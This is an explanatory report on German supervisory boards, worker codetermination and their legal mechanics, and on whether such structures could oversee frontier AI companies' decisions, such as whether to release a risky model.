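# Two-tier boards and codetermination as models for overseeing frontier AI companies

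## What are two-tier boards and codetermination, and why consider them for AI companies?

A two-tier board divides a company's leadership between two bodies. The management board runs the business, and the supervisory board appoints the managers, checks their work and can dismiss them. Nobody sits on both. Codetermination is the legal right of employees to take part in company decisions, which in this report mainly means through board seats. Germany has the best-known version of each, and Frankfurt School of Finance & Management's *The German Corporate Governance System* ranks them as the two features that most distinguish German companies internationally.

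Two-tier boards and codetermination are relevant to frontier AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, for two reasons. These companies' decisions affect far more people than their investors, and it is not obvious who inside the companies could stop a bad decision.

### What a board is for

A large company may have many thousands of shareholders, who own it but cannot run it. They elect a board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive, sets executives' pay and approves the biggest decisions, such as a merger. Owners have good reason to supervise managers. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that company directors, being "the managers rather of other people's money than of their own", will not watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over theirs. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), the paper that gave the problem its modern form,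 opens with that passage.

Economists call it the agency problem. One person (the principal) engages another (the agent) to do a job that involves making decisions on the principal's behalf. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. A chief executive might buy a rival firm mostly for the pleasure of running something bigger, or keep quiet about a failing project until after bonus season. The principal can spend money on monitoring, through audits, budget limits and the like. The agent can spend money on "bonding", meaning costly guarantees of good behaviour. Some divergence will remain anyway, and Jensen and Meckling call its cost the residual loss. Agency costs are the sum of the three:

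agency costs = monitoring costs + bonding costs + residual loss

In most such relationships every term is above zero. Owners who care only about money will therefore stop paying for checks once another check would cost more than it saves, and accept whatever the existing checks miss. That policy is sensible for padded expense accounts but less reassuring where a single missed problem could be a disaster.

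Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, explain how organisations keep these costs bearable. They divide a decision into four steps: proposing it (initiation), approving it (ratification), carrying it out (implementation), and measuring how it went and handing out the rewards (monitoring). The same people usually propose and carry out decisions, and Fama and Jensen call these two steps "decision management". They call approving and monitoring "decision control". They hypothesise that wherever the people managing decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences, the organisations that survive will give decision control to other people. A corner shop does not need this separation because the owner makes the decisions and also takes the losses. A listed company does need it, and Fama and Jensen argue that non-profits and large professional partnerships do too.

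Fama and Jensen argue that a form of organisation survives by delivering what customers want at the lowest price while covering its costs. The risk they consider falls on "residual claimants", the people entitled to whatever is left after everyone else has been paid, who in a company are the shareholders. Their argument doesn't imply that a surviving company will be careful with risks that fall on strangers.

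### One board or two

On a one-tier board, the usual form in the United States and Britain, executives and outside directors serve together. This puts the outside directors in an awkward position, because they help shape the strategy and then judge the colleagues they shaped it with. A two-tier system gives oversight to a separate board. In Germany, the management board runs the day-to-day business, while the supervisory board appoints the management board's members, sets their pay and approves major decisions. The law limits how far the supervisory board may interfere.

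The separation is less strict in practice than on paper. German supervisory boards also advise on strategy, and Frankfurt School of Finance & Management notes that the government commission in charge of the country's corporate governance code now wants them to act as a "strategic sparring partner". One-tier boards, meanwhile, have been moving towards separation. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed company law in 52 jurisdictions for its *Corporate Governance Factbook*. Among those that permit one-tier boards, 76% now require or encourage companies to have different people as chair and chief executive, up from 44% in 2014.

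The same survey shows that a compulsory second board is unusual. Twenty-four jurisdictions have one-tier boards, seven have two-tier boards, eighteen let companies choose, and three have hybrid systems. A 2023 revision of China's company law moved listed companies from two tiers to one, replacing the supervisory board with an audit committee of the board. None of this settles which form works better, but an American AI company's lawyers and investors will rarely have seen a two-tier board in the United States.

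### Worker directors and works councils

Germany has two channels of codetermination, which outsiders often confuse. Jäger and Schoefer (2026) compare them in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*. The first is the supervisory board, where companies with 500 to 2,000 employees must give a third of the seats to worker directors, whom employees or their unions choose. Above 2,000 employees, the share rises to half, though the shareholders' side keeps a tie-breaking vote.

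The second channel is the works council, an elected body that employees may set up in any workplace with at least five of them. It has no seats on any board. According to IG Metall, the German metalworkers' union, the council has a say in when the working day starts and ends, overtime, health and safety measures, training, and the design of workstations. It can enforce its rights in a labour court. About 40% of German workers have a works council, according to Jäger and Schoefer.

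At an AI company, a works council could contest the night shifts that engineers work before a launch. A worker director could vote on whether to launch at all, but only if the company's rules put that decision before the supervisory board.

Two-tier boards and worker directors can exist separately. Swedish employees have a legal right to appoint members to one-tier boards, while Estonia and Latvia have two-tier boards but no general right to employee seats. worker-participation.eu's *board level employee representation* compares 30 European states and finds that 14 require employee representation on boards in both the private and the public sector, most commonly with a third of the seats. In the Netherlands, the works council nominates the employee representatives, but they may not work for the company or for a union that bargains with it. An AI company could therefore adopt a separate supervisory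 board, worker directors, or both, and the arguments for the two are different.

### Mission oversight

Two-tier boards and codetermination developed around the interests of owners and workers. Frontier AI companies raise a further problem because several of them profess a public purpose, such as developing AI safely. They need mission oversight, meaning that somebody has to check that they keep to this purpose when it conflicts with profit or speed.

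Suppose a company has finished a new model. Customers are waiting, a rival will launch within weeks, and every forecast shows a healthy profit. But the company's safety staff think the model could give real help to someone planning an attack, and they want two more months to fix it. The board has to decide whether to delay the release.

Whether the board should delay the release depends on whom it serves, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the company is worth $20 billion, and a two-month delay would cost it $400 million in lost profit but remove the risk of a disaster. The safety staff put that risk at 1% if the model is released now, and the damage at $100 billion, nearly all of it to people who have never dealt with the company. The expected damage from releasing now is therefore $1 billion, so the delay is worth its cost for the world as a whole. But shareholders cannot lose more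 than the company is worth. Their expected loss from releasing is at most $200 million, half of what the delay would cost them, so a board that served them perfectly would release the model.

In this example there is no agency problem, because the managers are doing just what the owners would want, yet the outcome is still bad. Shareholders in a much richer company might well prefer to wait, because the company would have more to lose, but only if courts would make it pay for the harm. Even then, a large enough catastrophe would exceed any company's assets. Mission oversight means that somebody with authority has to weigh the safety staff's objection against the company's purpose as well as its share price. The safety staff won't always win, since they may have the odds wrong, and delaying a useful model also harms the public.

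It is also harder to hold a board accountable for overseeing a company's mission than for protecting shareholders' interests. Shareholders who dislike a board can vote it out or sell their shares, but the people a reckless model release would harm have no vote or shares and usually don't know a decision is being made.

### The case for looking at these models

Commercial pressure is one reason to consider these models. In a 2024 open letter, AI workers joined by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Other high-risk industries deal with such incentives partly by separating the people who assess risks from the people who make decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored AI companies' published safety policies and found little such separation. OpenAI and the South Korean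 company Naver each scored 90% for having a board risk committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety, and no other company scored above 25%. Microsoft had the highest score for independent internal audit, at 50%. The scores measure only written commitments, so a company with good unwritten practices would look worse than it is, though such practices are easier to drop under competitive pressure.

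Government regulation would be the natural remedy, but Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, argues that insiders know so much more about AI, and so much sooner, that regulators are stuck between rules that stifle useful work and rules that the industry has shaped to suit itself. Ferreras, a sociologist at the University of Louvain, concludes that intervention should happen inside the company, among the people who build the systems. The signatories of the 2024 letter wrote that, without effective government oversight, current and former employees like themselves are among the few people who can hold these companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements keep them quiet. A worker director would at least have a formal place to raise concerns.

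Ferreras wants to go much further than German law, with a second chamber of workers that could veto the company's main strategic decisions. The letter only partly supports that proposal, because its signatories also wrote that they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would be enough, and a workers' chamber would be highly bespoke.

### The doubt

These institutions were built for other purposes. The agency theory behind boards is about protecting investors, as the example of the delayed model shows. Codetermination came out of industrial conflict. *Codetermination and power in the workplace*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, traces it to November 1918, when German employers facing the threat of revolution agreed to works councils in firms with 50 or more employees. In 1948, the Allied occupying powers went further with a statute that gave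 workers half the board seats in large iron, coal and steel companies.

That second episode complicates the doubt a little. Leading figures in German heavy industry had helped finance the Nazis and supplied the machinery of both world wars, and the Allies wanted to make sure this could not happen again. So parity, meaning equal numbers of worker and shareholder seats, began partly as protection for outsiders against what a company might do. But it was meant to protect them by spreading power more widely, and was not designed to catch a particular dangerous product before it left the factory.

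The behavior of today's worker directors gives more reason for caution. According to EPI's reading of surveys, interviews and case studies, they mostly pass information between workers and the board and have little effect on top-level decisions. They often defer to the shareholders' side, because workers also benefit when the company does well. In the case of the delayed model, deferring to shareholders would be a mistake.

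Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, raises a broader objection. According to a December 2023 report in Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, he argues that once an AI system has become uncontrollable, it will be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug", and that no innovation in corporate governance can replace public governance of catastrophic risks in the long term. This seems right as an argument against relying on boards alone, but it has less force against a board that acts before release, while the system can still be shut down.

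Tallarita was writing just after the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) lists concerns about AI safety among the explanations for the dismissal. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the prospect of Altman leaving for Microsoft with key team members forced the reversal.

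### Power, information and independence

An overseer of any kind, in a steelworks or an AI company, has to pass three tests.

The first is power, meaning whether the overseer can block a decision or remove the people who made it, and whether the veto or dismissal would hold once managers, investors and staff pushed back. In 2023, OpenAI's board had the formal authority to dismiss its chief executive but could not make the dismissal last.

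Second, the overseer must learn of a danger while there is still time to act, and preferably not only from the managers whose plans are in question. Fama and Jensen explain that this is hard in any complex organisation because the knowledge that matters is scattered among many people and difficult to pass on. If the safety staff's worry about the new model reaches the supervisory board as one reassuring line in a slide deck, the board's right to say no is of little use.

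The third test is independence, or whether the overseer can say no without losing a job, a lot of money or the goodwill of the people it supervises. This includes independence from any single faction, whether a founder, a large investor or the workforce.

It is hard for a director to be both well informed about a company's models and independent of the company. The people who know most about a model are the ones who built it, and their pay and careers depend on the company. An outsider with no stake in the company may have to rely on the chief executive's account of what the model can do. A supervisory board of outsiders and a few worker directors is one way to try to get both knowledge and independence, and German companies have been trying it for decades.

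## What can a German supervisory board do, and what is it barred from doing?

German companies have had supervisory boards since the late 19th century, when the state stopped approving and supervising corporations itself, according to *The German Law of and Experience with the Supervisory Board*. The board's powers now come from the Stock Corporation Act of 1965 (Aktiengesetz, or AktG), which gives it considerable power to block actions but very little to initiate them. The official English translation, juris' *Stock Corporation Act* (1965), includes amendments up to February 2023. Parliament amended the Act again in February 2026, but the main rules on the two boards are the same in substance in the newer German text, reproduced in Omnilex's *Aktiengesetz (AktG)*.

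### Who runs the company

Under section 76, the management board runs the company "on its own responsibility". The supervisory board cannot order it to build or close a factory. The shareholders cannot do so either, because section 119 lets them decide a question of management only if the management board asks them to. Even a founder with 90% of the shares could not order the managers to launch a product. The founder could replace the shareholders' members on the supervisory board, then wait for the new members to appoint managers willing to launch it.

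This independence belongs to the stock corporation. In a GmbH, the German private limited company, the owners can give the managers binding instructions.

Neither the company's articles of association (its founding rules) nor the management board's own procedures may let one manager, even the chief executive, overrule the majority of the board.

### Appointing and dismissing managers

Section 84 lets the supervisory board appoint and reappoint managers for up to five years at a time. Frankfurt School of Finance & Management notes that a company's articles of association cannot give this power to the shareholders, and that many companies have recently shortened the average term to two or three years.

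Short terms matter because managers are hard to remove before their terms end. The supervisory board needs "grave cause", such as a gross breach of duty, an inability to manage the company properly, or a vote of no confidence by the shareholders (unless their grounds are plainly irrelevant). Other causes can qualify, but an ordinary disagreement about strategy or risk is not on the list. A board that merely thinks the chief executive takes too much risk may have to wait for the term to end. If the company's interests require it, the board can also call a shareholders' meeting, where the shareholders might withdraw their confidence.

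Once the board dismisses a manager, the dismissal takes effect and stands until a court finally rules against it. The manager's employment contract is separate, so the company may have to keep paying them after the dismissal. This legal protection would not have helped OpenAI's board in 2023, whose dismissal of Sam Altman was lawful but did not last.

The supervisory board also sets the managers' pay. In a listed company, bonuses should as a rule depend on results over several years. If the company's position worsens so much that the managers' pay becomes unfair to the company, the board should cut it. The full supervisory board must make all these decisions rather than leave them to a committee.

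### What the board gets to know

Section 90 obliges the management board to report regularly to the supervisory board, on the following timetable.

| Subject of the report | When it is due |
|---|---|
| Business policy and planning, with reasons for any departure from earlier targets | At least once a year, and promptly if circumstances change |
| Profitability, especially the return on equity | At the meeting that discusses the annual accounts |
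| Sales, the course of business and the company's economic position | At least every quarter |
| Transactions that could greatly affect profitability or liquidity | If possible, early enough for the board to respond before the deal |

Nearly everything that managers must report to the supervisory board concerns money. A dangerous flaw in a product isn't listed separately, and would probably come under the "other important events" that managers must report to the board's chair. The chair then has until the next meeting to tell the other members. A listed company's supervisory board need only meet four times a year, so the next meeting can be months away.

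The board, or any single member, can demand a report on the company's affairs at any time, though the report always goes to the whole board. A single member can also demand a meeting, and can call one personally if the chair does nothing. These rights protect a lone member who has heard something alarming, such as a worker director alerted by colleagues, but they are not much use to a member who suspects nothing.

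Section 105 bars anyone from sitting on the management board and the supervisory board at once. As a rule, it also excludes from the supervisory board permanent deputies of the managers and senior staff with general authority to sign for the company. In one narrow exception, a supervisory board member may stand in for a missing manager for up to a year, but may not do any supervisory work during that time.

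The board can check what managers tell it. Under section 111(2), it can inspect the company's books, records and assets, assign individual members to do so, or hire outside experts for particular tasks. At an AI company, the board could presumably hire specialists to test a model before release. This reading stretches the section a little, since the text mentions cash, securities and goods, and its drafters in 1965 did not have neural networks in mind.

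Since the reforms that followed the collapse of the payments company Wirecard, audit committee members can question the heads of certain departments below the management board. They must do so through the committee's chair, who must share the answers with the whole committee. The management board must be told promptly about the questioning.

### The consent list

Section 111(4) prohibits transferring management of the company to the supervisory board. But it also requires every German stock corporation to have a consent list, which names types of transaction that the managers may carry out only with the supervisory board's consent. Either the articles or the supervisory board must set the list.

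The Act mostly leaves open which transactions need the supervisory board's consent. A company might list acquisitions, large loans and new factories. The supervisory board can add to the list by resolution, without asking the managers or the shareholders. This is probably its most useful power when the business changes and new dangers appear. The full supervisory board must decide what goes on the list, but it can let a committee decide whether to consent in individual cases.

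For listed companies, section 111b also requires the supervisory board's prior consent to deals with related parties, such as a controlling shareholder, if they are worth more than 1.5% of the company's fixed and current assets. Members with a conflict of interest cannot vote. An AI company that bought its computing power from a major investor might come under this rule, unless the investor's stake was too small to make it a related party or the deal was ordinary business on market terms.

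The right of consent lets the supervisory board block a decision, such as buying a competitor, but not order the managers to make a different one. This is rarely a great handicap in financial decisions, where the usual worry is that managers will do too much. It matters more for safety, because much of that work requires managers to act, for example by hiring security engineers or repairing a system that customers already use. If model releases required the board's consent, it could withhold consent until the managers had fixed the model, which comes close to giving an instruction. Once the model was on sale, the board could only withhold consent to the next release or rely on persuasion, the managers' pay and the threat of dismissal.

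### A disputed acquisition

Suppose a listed engineering company has put all acquisitions above €500 million on its consent list, and the managers want to buy a competitor for €2 billion.

The managers must tell the supervisory board about the planned acquisition, if possible while it can still respond. *Rechte und Pflichten des Aufsichtsrats*, a German guide to the board's rights and duties, says that a report on a planned acquisition must describe the project in full. The board reads the report, asks for more figures and hires its own valuer, who thinks the competitor is worth €1.4 billion. The board then votes against the acquisition.

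If the supervisory board refuses to approve a deal, the managers can drop it, come back with a better price, or ask the shareholders to overrule the refusal. Only the management board can ask for this vote, so shareholders who like the deal cannot revive it on their own. Overruling the refusal takes at least three-quarters of the votes cast. A company's articles can neither raise nor lower this threshold, because the German text of the law rules out any other majority, although the English translation rules out only a higher one.

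If a company has 100 million shares and the holders of 80 million vote, the managers need 60 million votes to override the veto. A family with 60% of the company could supply them alone. If no one held a large block, the holders of just over 20 million shares could keep the veto in place. Large blocks are common in Germany, where the three largest shareholders together hold more than half the equity in 62% of companies, against 17% in the United States, according to OECD figures that Frankfurt School of Finance & Management quotes. But an owner that large will seldom need the override, because it will already have chosen most or all of the shareholders' members on the supervisory board.

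Calling the shareholders' meeting takes at least 30 days, and the seller may not wait, so a refusal can end a deal that most shareholders would have liked. A refusal would have a similar effect on a model release at a company whose rival was about to launch, because a month's delay might lose most of the release's value.

If the managers sign a deal to buy a competitor after the supervisory board has refused consent, the deal generally still binds the company. Under Section 82 of the German Stock Corporation Act, the management board's power to represent the company to outsiders cannot be restricted, so the refusal binds the managers only in their dealings with the company. The supervisory board could try to dismiss them and claim damages. That may be an adequate remedy for an acquisition, because the company can resell the business and seek to recover any loss from the managers. It would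 not be adequate if the managers had made a dangerous AI model available for anyone to download, because damages would not retrieve the copies.

### Secrecy and liability

Section 116 holds supervisory board members to much the same duty of care as managers and requires them to keep the board's confidential reports and discussions secret. It has no exception for a member who loses a vote on a safety question and wants to warn the public, though other laws may protect some whistleblowers.

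Members who breach their duties must compensate the company for the resulting damage, and if it is disputed whether they were careful, they must prove that they were. Under the "business judgement rule", however, there is no breach if a member could reasonably believe that a decision rested on adequate information and served the company's best interests. The rule covers mistaken refusals as well as mistaken approvals, so a board that delayed a product on reasonable evidence would face little risk of liability if the danger turned out not to exist.

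Germany's rules on managers' liability were strict on paper but seldom led to lawsuits until 1997, according to a 2022 post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs. That year, Germany's highest civil court ruled in ARAG/Garmenbeck that the supervisory board must sue managers who have violated their duties. Supervisory board members who fail to do so may themselves be liable. The ruling and the losses of the financial crisis have since led to more cases.

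This is awkward for the board if it approved the decision that went wrong. Under section 93, its approval does not excuse the managers, but the lawsuit may show that the board gave its approval carelessly. A lawful shareholder resolution does protect the managers from claims by the company, so managers with a risky plan have a personal reason to put it to the shareholders, even if the supervisory board supports it.

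This liability covers only losses to the company. Harm to outsiders counts only to the extent that it causes the company a loss, and section 93 gives the claim to the company and, in some cases, its creditors. These rules would not make a company pay for damage that exceeds the company's own value, which was the problem in the example of the delayed model.

### Whose interest the board serves

The Act refers to the "best interests of the company" without defining them. German lawyers interpret the phrase using the concept of *Unternehmensinteresse*, the interest of the enterprise, which they generally take to cover shareholders, employees and the public. The two boards are supposed to balance these groups' interests, but nobody has specified exactly how much weight each should get. Fleischer (2018) treats *Unternehmensinteresse* as a key concept of German stock corporation law and discusses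 recent efforts to restore the common good as one of that law's objectives.

The same standard applies to worker directors. *Grundzüge der Unternehmensmitbestimmung in Deutschland* (2026), an overview by the German parliament's research service, describes the interests of the whole enterprise as central to codetermination. Worker directors have the same duties and liability as the shareholders' members and take no instructions from anyone, including the union that nominated them.

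For mission oversight, this is better than a board that serves shareholders alone. In the example of the delayed model, a German supervisory board could lawfully give some weight to the outsiders at risk and refuse to release the model. But it could probably also approve the release by citing the benefits for jobs, customers and investors, so the standard requires fairly little of a careless board.

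### Writing a mission into the articles

A two-tier board therefore has no mission of its own beyond the company's interest. According to *Corporate Purpose*, a guide by the law firm CMS, German law does not require a company to adopt any wider purpose or to put one in its articles. A company that wants its supervisory board to guard a mission has to write the mission into its articles, and section 23 limits how far it can do so. The articles may depart from the Act only where the Act expressly permits it, and may add to it only on matters the Act has not already settled.

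Within those limits, founders can still put quite a lot in the articles. The articles must state the company's line of business, and they could probably add that the company will develop AI only in ways that are safe for the public. Managers must follow any valid restrictions the articles place on them. The articles can also add items to the consent list, require particular expertise of the supervisory board members elected by shareholders, and make those members harder to remove than under the usual three-quarters vote.

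A company's articles of association can give a named shareholder the right to appoint supervisory board members directly and to recall them at any time. A foundation could use this right to act as a mission guardian, a body with power over the company that exists to protect its purpose rather than its investors. The foundation would have to be a shareholder, though on the wording of section 101 of the Stock Corporation Act, a single share might be enough. Such rights can cover at most a third of the shareholders' seats, so on a 20-member board with ten worker directors, the foundation could appoint three people and would need eight more votes for a majority.

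The articles of association cannot let the foundation choose the managers, let the supervisory board give them orders, or make the board's veto final. However firmly the founders worded a clause on dangerous models, the managers could ask the shareholders to override the board's refusal, which would take three-quarters of the votes cast. A mission guardian in a German stock corporation would therefore need to keep more than a quarter of the votes on its side, by owning shares or persuading other shareholders.

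Shareholders can also change the mission itself, because they can normally amend the articles with a three-quarters majority, although the articles can require a larger one. *Incorporating Purpose* makes the general point that traditional corporate law neither protects a purpose nor makes it enforceable over time, because shareholders control the purpose. In an interview for the Max Planck Institute's *Corporate purpose from a company law perspective* (2021), Fleischer called the US benefit corporation, a form that combines profit with the common good, "a forward-looking example" and thought that calls for a similar German form deserved serious consideration.

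### The choice open to European companies

In Germany, a European company (*Societas Europaea*, or SE), a form of stock corporation under EU law, can choose a one-tier board instead of a two-tier board. In the one-tier version, an administrative board replaces the supervisory board, and managing directors run the business (Nase and Neumann, *Corporate Governance 2026*).

Most German SEs have chosen two tiers even though they could have chosen one, according to Frankfurt School of Finance & Management. Habit may explain this as much as confidence in the model does, since a German company's owners, lawyers and banks all know how a supervisory board works. *The German Law of and Experience with the Supervisory Board* finds neither system clearly superior and considers each country's choice heavily dependent on its history.

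Germany's codetermination laws do not apply to an SE. The company instead negotiates an agreement with a body that represents its employees across the European Economic Area. Nase and Neumann explain that the new SE generally keeps the level of codetermination the old company had. If the old company had no worker directors and did not need any, the agreement need not provide for them. An AI start-up that became an SE while it had 300 employees could in principle grow to several thousand without having a worker director on its board.

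## How do workers get board seats, and how much power do the seats carry?

Three German laws give employees seats on supervisory boards, and the company's size and industry determine which one applies. The coal and steel law gives workers the most power, even though they hold slightly less than half the seats, because a neutral member has the deciding vote. In other large companies, workers hold exactly half the seats, but the shareholders' side can win any vote if it stays united.

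| | One-third regime | Parity regime | Coal and steel regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the law | 2004 | 1976 | 1951 |
| Employees needed | More than 500 | More than 2,000 | More than 1,000 |
| Size of the board | A multiple of three, up to 21 | 12, 16 or 20 | Normally 11 |
| Worker seats | A third | Half | Five of 11 |
| Who prevails if the two sides disagree | The shareholders' majority | The chair, whom the shareholders' side can choose | The neutral member |

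### Three ways of dividing the seats

In smaller companies, the *Act on One-Third Participation of Employees in the Supervisory Board* (2004, published in English by the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection) gives workers a third of the board's seats. The Stock Corporation Act, translated in LawEuro's *Supervisory board. Constitution of the stock corporation*, allows up to 21 board members at a company with more than €10 million in share capital. Seven members of a board that size would be worker directors. They could ask questions and demand reports, but the other 14 members could outvote them by voting together.

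The *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976), usually called the Codetermination Act, requires companies with more than 2,000 employees to give employees and shareholders equal numbers of seats on the supervisory board. The board has 12 members in companies with up to 10,000 employees, 16 in those with up to 20,000, and 20 in larger ones. A smaller company can adopt one of the larger board sizes in its articles.

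The coal and steel law is the oldest of the three. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Co-determination Law* (1951), British officials in the Ruhr liked the unions' plan for equal representation, and the model took effect there in 1947 despite employers' opposition. After the Federal Republic was founded in 1949, employers wanted to abolish the model and unions wanted to extend it. The 1951 Act kept it only for coal and steel, and the Act now covers few companies.

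In a German coal and steel company, shareholders and workers each have five members on the supervisory board, and the two sides have to agree on an eleventh. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the eleventh member may not represent a union or an employers' association, and breaks the tie if the others split five to five. A labour director also sits on the management board, with an equal vote. Under the 1951 Act, the supervisory board cannot appoint the labour director if most of its worker members vote against the appointment.

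The neutral member casts the deciding vote when owners and workers disagree, which could be useful for mission oversight, but is neutral only between capital and labour. If owners and workers both wanted to release a risky product, they would outvote the neutral member ten to one.

### Who fills the worker seats

In the one-third regime, works councils and groups of employees nominate candidates, and all employees aged 18 or over can vote in a secret, direct election. An employee group's list needs signatures from a tenth of eligible voters, or from 100 of them. The law reserves no seats for unions. If there are only one or two worker seats, company employees must fill them. If there are more, at least two must go to employees, and outside union officials can run for the rest.

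The Codetermination Act guarantees unions two seats on a board of 12 or 16 and three on a board of 20. Only a union with members in the company or its group can nominate candidates for these seats, and the workforce elects them. Companies with up to 8,000 employees normally hold direct elections. In larger ones, employees usually elect delegates, roughly one for every 90 voters, who choose the worker directors. Candidates from the workforce must have worked there for at least a year. Most of the employees elected are works council members, according to the union-linked Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Mitbestimmte Unternehmen sind bei Digitalisierung erfolgreicher* (2026).

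One worker seat must go to a member of the executive staff, meaning the senior managers below the management board. Other executives nominate the candidates. On a 12-member board, the workers' side consists of three ordinary employees, two union representatives and one senior manager. That manager's career may depend on the people the board supervises, so he or she is the worker representative the shareholders' side is most likely to win over.

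Like the other board members, worker directors take no instructions and must keep the board's secrets. A worker director who learns of a plan to close a factory may not be free to warn the people who work there. Voters can still recall a representative. Under the One-Third Participation Act, a works council or a fifth of the voters can start the process, and removal needs three-quarters of the votes cast.

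The same Act forbids anyone to obstruct worker directors, or to disadvantage or favour them because of their board work, including in their careers. This gives worker directors some protection if they oppose the chief executive, though it may be hard to prove why one was not promoted.

### A tied vote on a 12-member board

Suppose a company with 6,000 employees wants to sell a division, and its consent list covers such sales. The six shareholder members support the sale and the six worker members oppose it.

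The first ballot ends 6–6. A motion needs a majority of the votes cast, so for the moment the managers do not have consent. The board can then vote again on the same question, even in the same meeting. If the second ballot also ties, section 29 of the Act gives the chair a second vote:

shareholders' side: 6 votes + 1 casting vote = 7

workers' side: 6 votes

The board approves the sale by 7 votes to 6. The chair does not have to use the casting vote, and some chairs may prefer to seek a compromise, but the workers' side cannot block its use. The casting vote does not pass to the deputy if the chair is absent, but the chair can send both votes in writing.

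The result changes as soon as one person breaks ranks.

| How the members vote on the sale | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides stay united, second ballot | 7, with the casting vote | 6 | Approved |
| One shareholder member votes with the workers | 5 | 7 | Refused |
| One shareholder member abstains | 5 | 6 | Refused |
| One worker director votes with the shareholders | 7 | 5 | Approved |

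A united workers' side can therefore win a vote if just one shareholder member abstains. Parity gives workers some influence that doesn't show in the final count, because a chair who is unsure of a colleague's vote has a reason to bargain before the meeting. On a 12-member board in a one-third regime, the four worker directors would need at least three of the eight shareholder members to vote with them, or at least five to abstain, to win.

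The same voting rules would apply to the release of the risky AI model if releases were on the consent list. Six worker directors who shared the safety staff's worry could delay approval on the first ballot, then lose on the second. To stop the release, they would have to persuade one director from the other side, and even then the managers could ask the shareholders to override the refusal.

### Choosing the chair and the managers

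Who chooses the chair matters a great deal because the chair has the casting vote. Under Section 27 of the Act, the whole board first tries to elect a chair and a deputy by a two-thirds majority, which is eight votes out of 12. A workers' candidate would need the votes of all six worker directors and two shareholder members. If nobody gets eight votes, a second ballot follows in which the shareholder members elect the chair and the worker directors elect the deputy. The shareholder members can therefore always get the chair they want by refusing to compromise in the first ballot.

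Appointing a member of the management board takes up to three ballots, under section 31:

1. A candidate needs two-thirds of the board's members, or eight votes out of 12.
2. If no candidate gets that many, a committee with two members from each side has a month to propose a solution. The board then votes again, and a majority of its members, seven out of 12, is enough.
3. If that fails too, the board holds another ballot in which the chair has two votes. Six shareholder members can now supply the seven votes.

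Worker directors can delay an appointment for about a month, but they cannot prevent it. They can also make the disagreement obvious to the candidate, who may not want to start the job with half the board opposed. The same steps apply to dismissing a manager. In a crisis the delay could help either side, since a chief executive whom the shareholder members want to remove quickly would have about a month to rally support.

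According to *50 Jahre Mitbestimmungsgesetz* (Göres, 2026), the German Trade Union Confederation opposed the 1976 law because of the casting vote, while the employers' confederation opposed it as a restriction on entrepreneurial freedom. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law in March 1979, partly because shareholders kept the last word and the law therefore did not restrict their property rights too far. The casting vote that the unions opposed thus helped the law survive. A German law that gave workers a truly equal vote in all large companies might be harder to defend in court.

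### Organisations exempt because of their purpose

The one-third law and the Codetermination Act both exempt companies that "directly and essentially" pursue political, religious, charitable, educational, scientific or artistic aims, as well as companies whose main aim is to report news or express opinions. The exemptions apply regardless of size, so a newspaper publisher with 5,000 employees need not have any worker directors.

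The exemption protects an organization's purpose from other interests on its board. A publisher who wanted to run a conservative newspaper might struggle if a left-leaning staff elected half the people who choose its managers. For newspapers and broadcasters, the law refers directly to the constitutional guarantee of press freedom.

German lawmakers exempted the organisations where purpose matters most, including mainly scientific ones, because they saw employee board seats as a possible threat to that purpose. This counts against expecting worker directors to guard a company's mission. But the lawmakers were protecting the freedom of founders and owners to pursue their chosen purpose, and the exemption does nothing about owners who abandon that purpose for money. That may well be the greater danger at a frontier AI company with profit-seeking investors. Such a company would probably struggle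 to qualify for the exemption anyway, since it would have to show that its aims were mainly scientific while it sold models to millions of customers.

### How companies avoid the law

Many companies that look large enough for parity do not have it. The Institute for Codetermination and Corporate Governance (I.M.U.) of the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung published figures through the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in October 2026 showing that just under 57% of large German companies, excluding exempt ones, had a parity board in 2025. The share was about 60% in 2022 and a little over 67% in 2019. The institute counts at least 3.18 million employees without parity in around 500 companies, which is about 700,000 more employees than in 2022, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Bericht*.

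The institute favours codetermination, and many of the arrangements it describes as depriving workers of parity are legal. Its expert Sebastian Sick says that companies increasingly use legal routes to avoid parity. The decline is still large for a six-year period, and it shows how much the law's effect depends on the legal form companies choose.

Converting to a European company (SE) is one such route, because an SE generally keeps the level of codetermination it started with. Suppose a stock corporation has 1,900 employees in Germany and a 12-member supervisory board with four worker directors. If it grows past 2,000 employees as a stock corporation, its workers become entitled to six seats. If it becomes an SE first, they can still have only four, even if the company later employs 10,000 people. Only one in six SEs with more than 2,000 employees has parity, according to figures from Sick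 that the Wissenschaftliche Dienste quote. Some companies may have become SEs for other reasons, such as easier mergers or moves between European countries.

The European Court of Justice has both tightened and loosened these rules. In 2022 it ruled on SAP, a German software company that had converted to an SE and planned a smaller board without a separate election for union candidates. The court held that the conversion had to preserve the unions' guaranteed seats. In 2024 it considered a holding company that had been set up as an SE without employees and later took control of subsidiaries that had them. The founders had not negotiated over worker participation, and the court decided that EU law did not require the company to do so afterwards.

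Companies can also avoid codetermination by operating in Germany through a foreign legal form, because the German laws cover only the types of company they list. Corporate groups can avoid it by keeping each company below a threshold. The Codetermination Act counts the employees of subsidiaries towards the parent's total, but the one-third law does so only if the parent has a formal control agreement or has fully integrated the subsidiary. Sick estimates that closing this gap could extend codetermination to up to 1,500 more companies. Some companies ignore the law.

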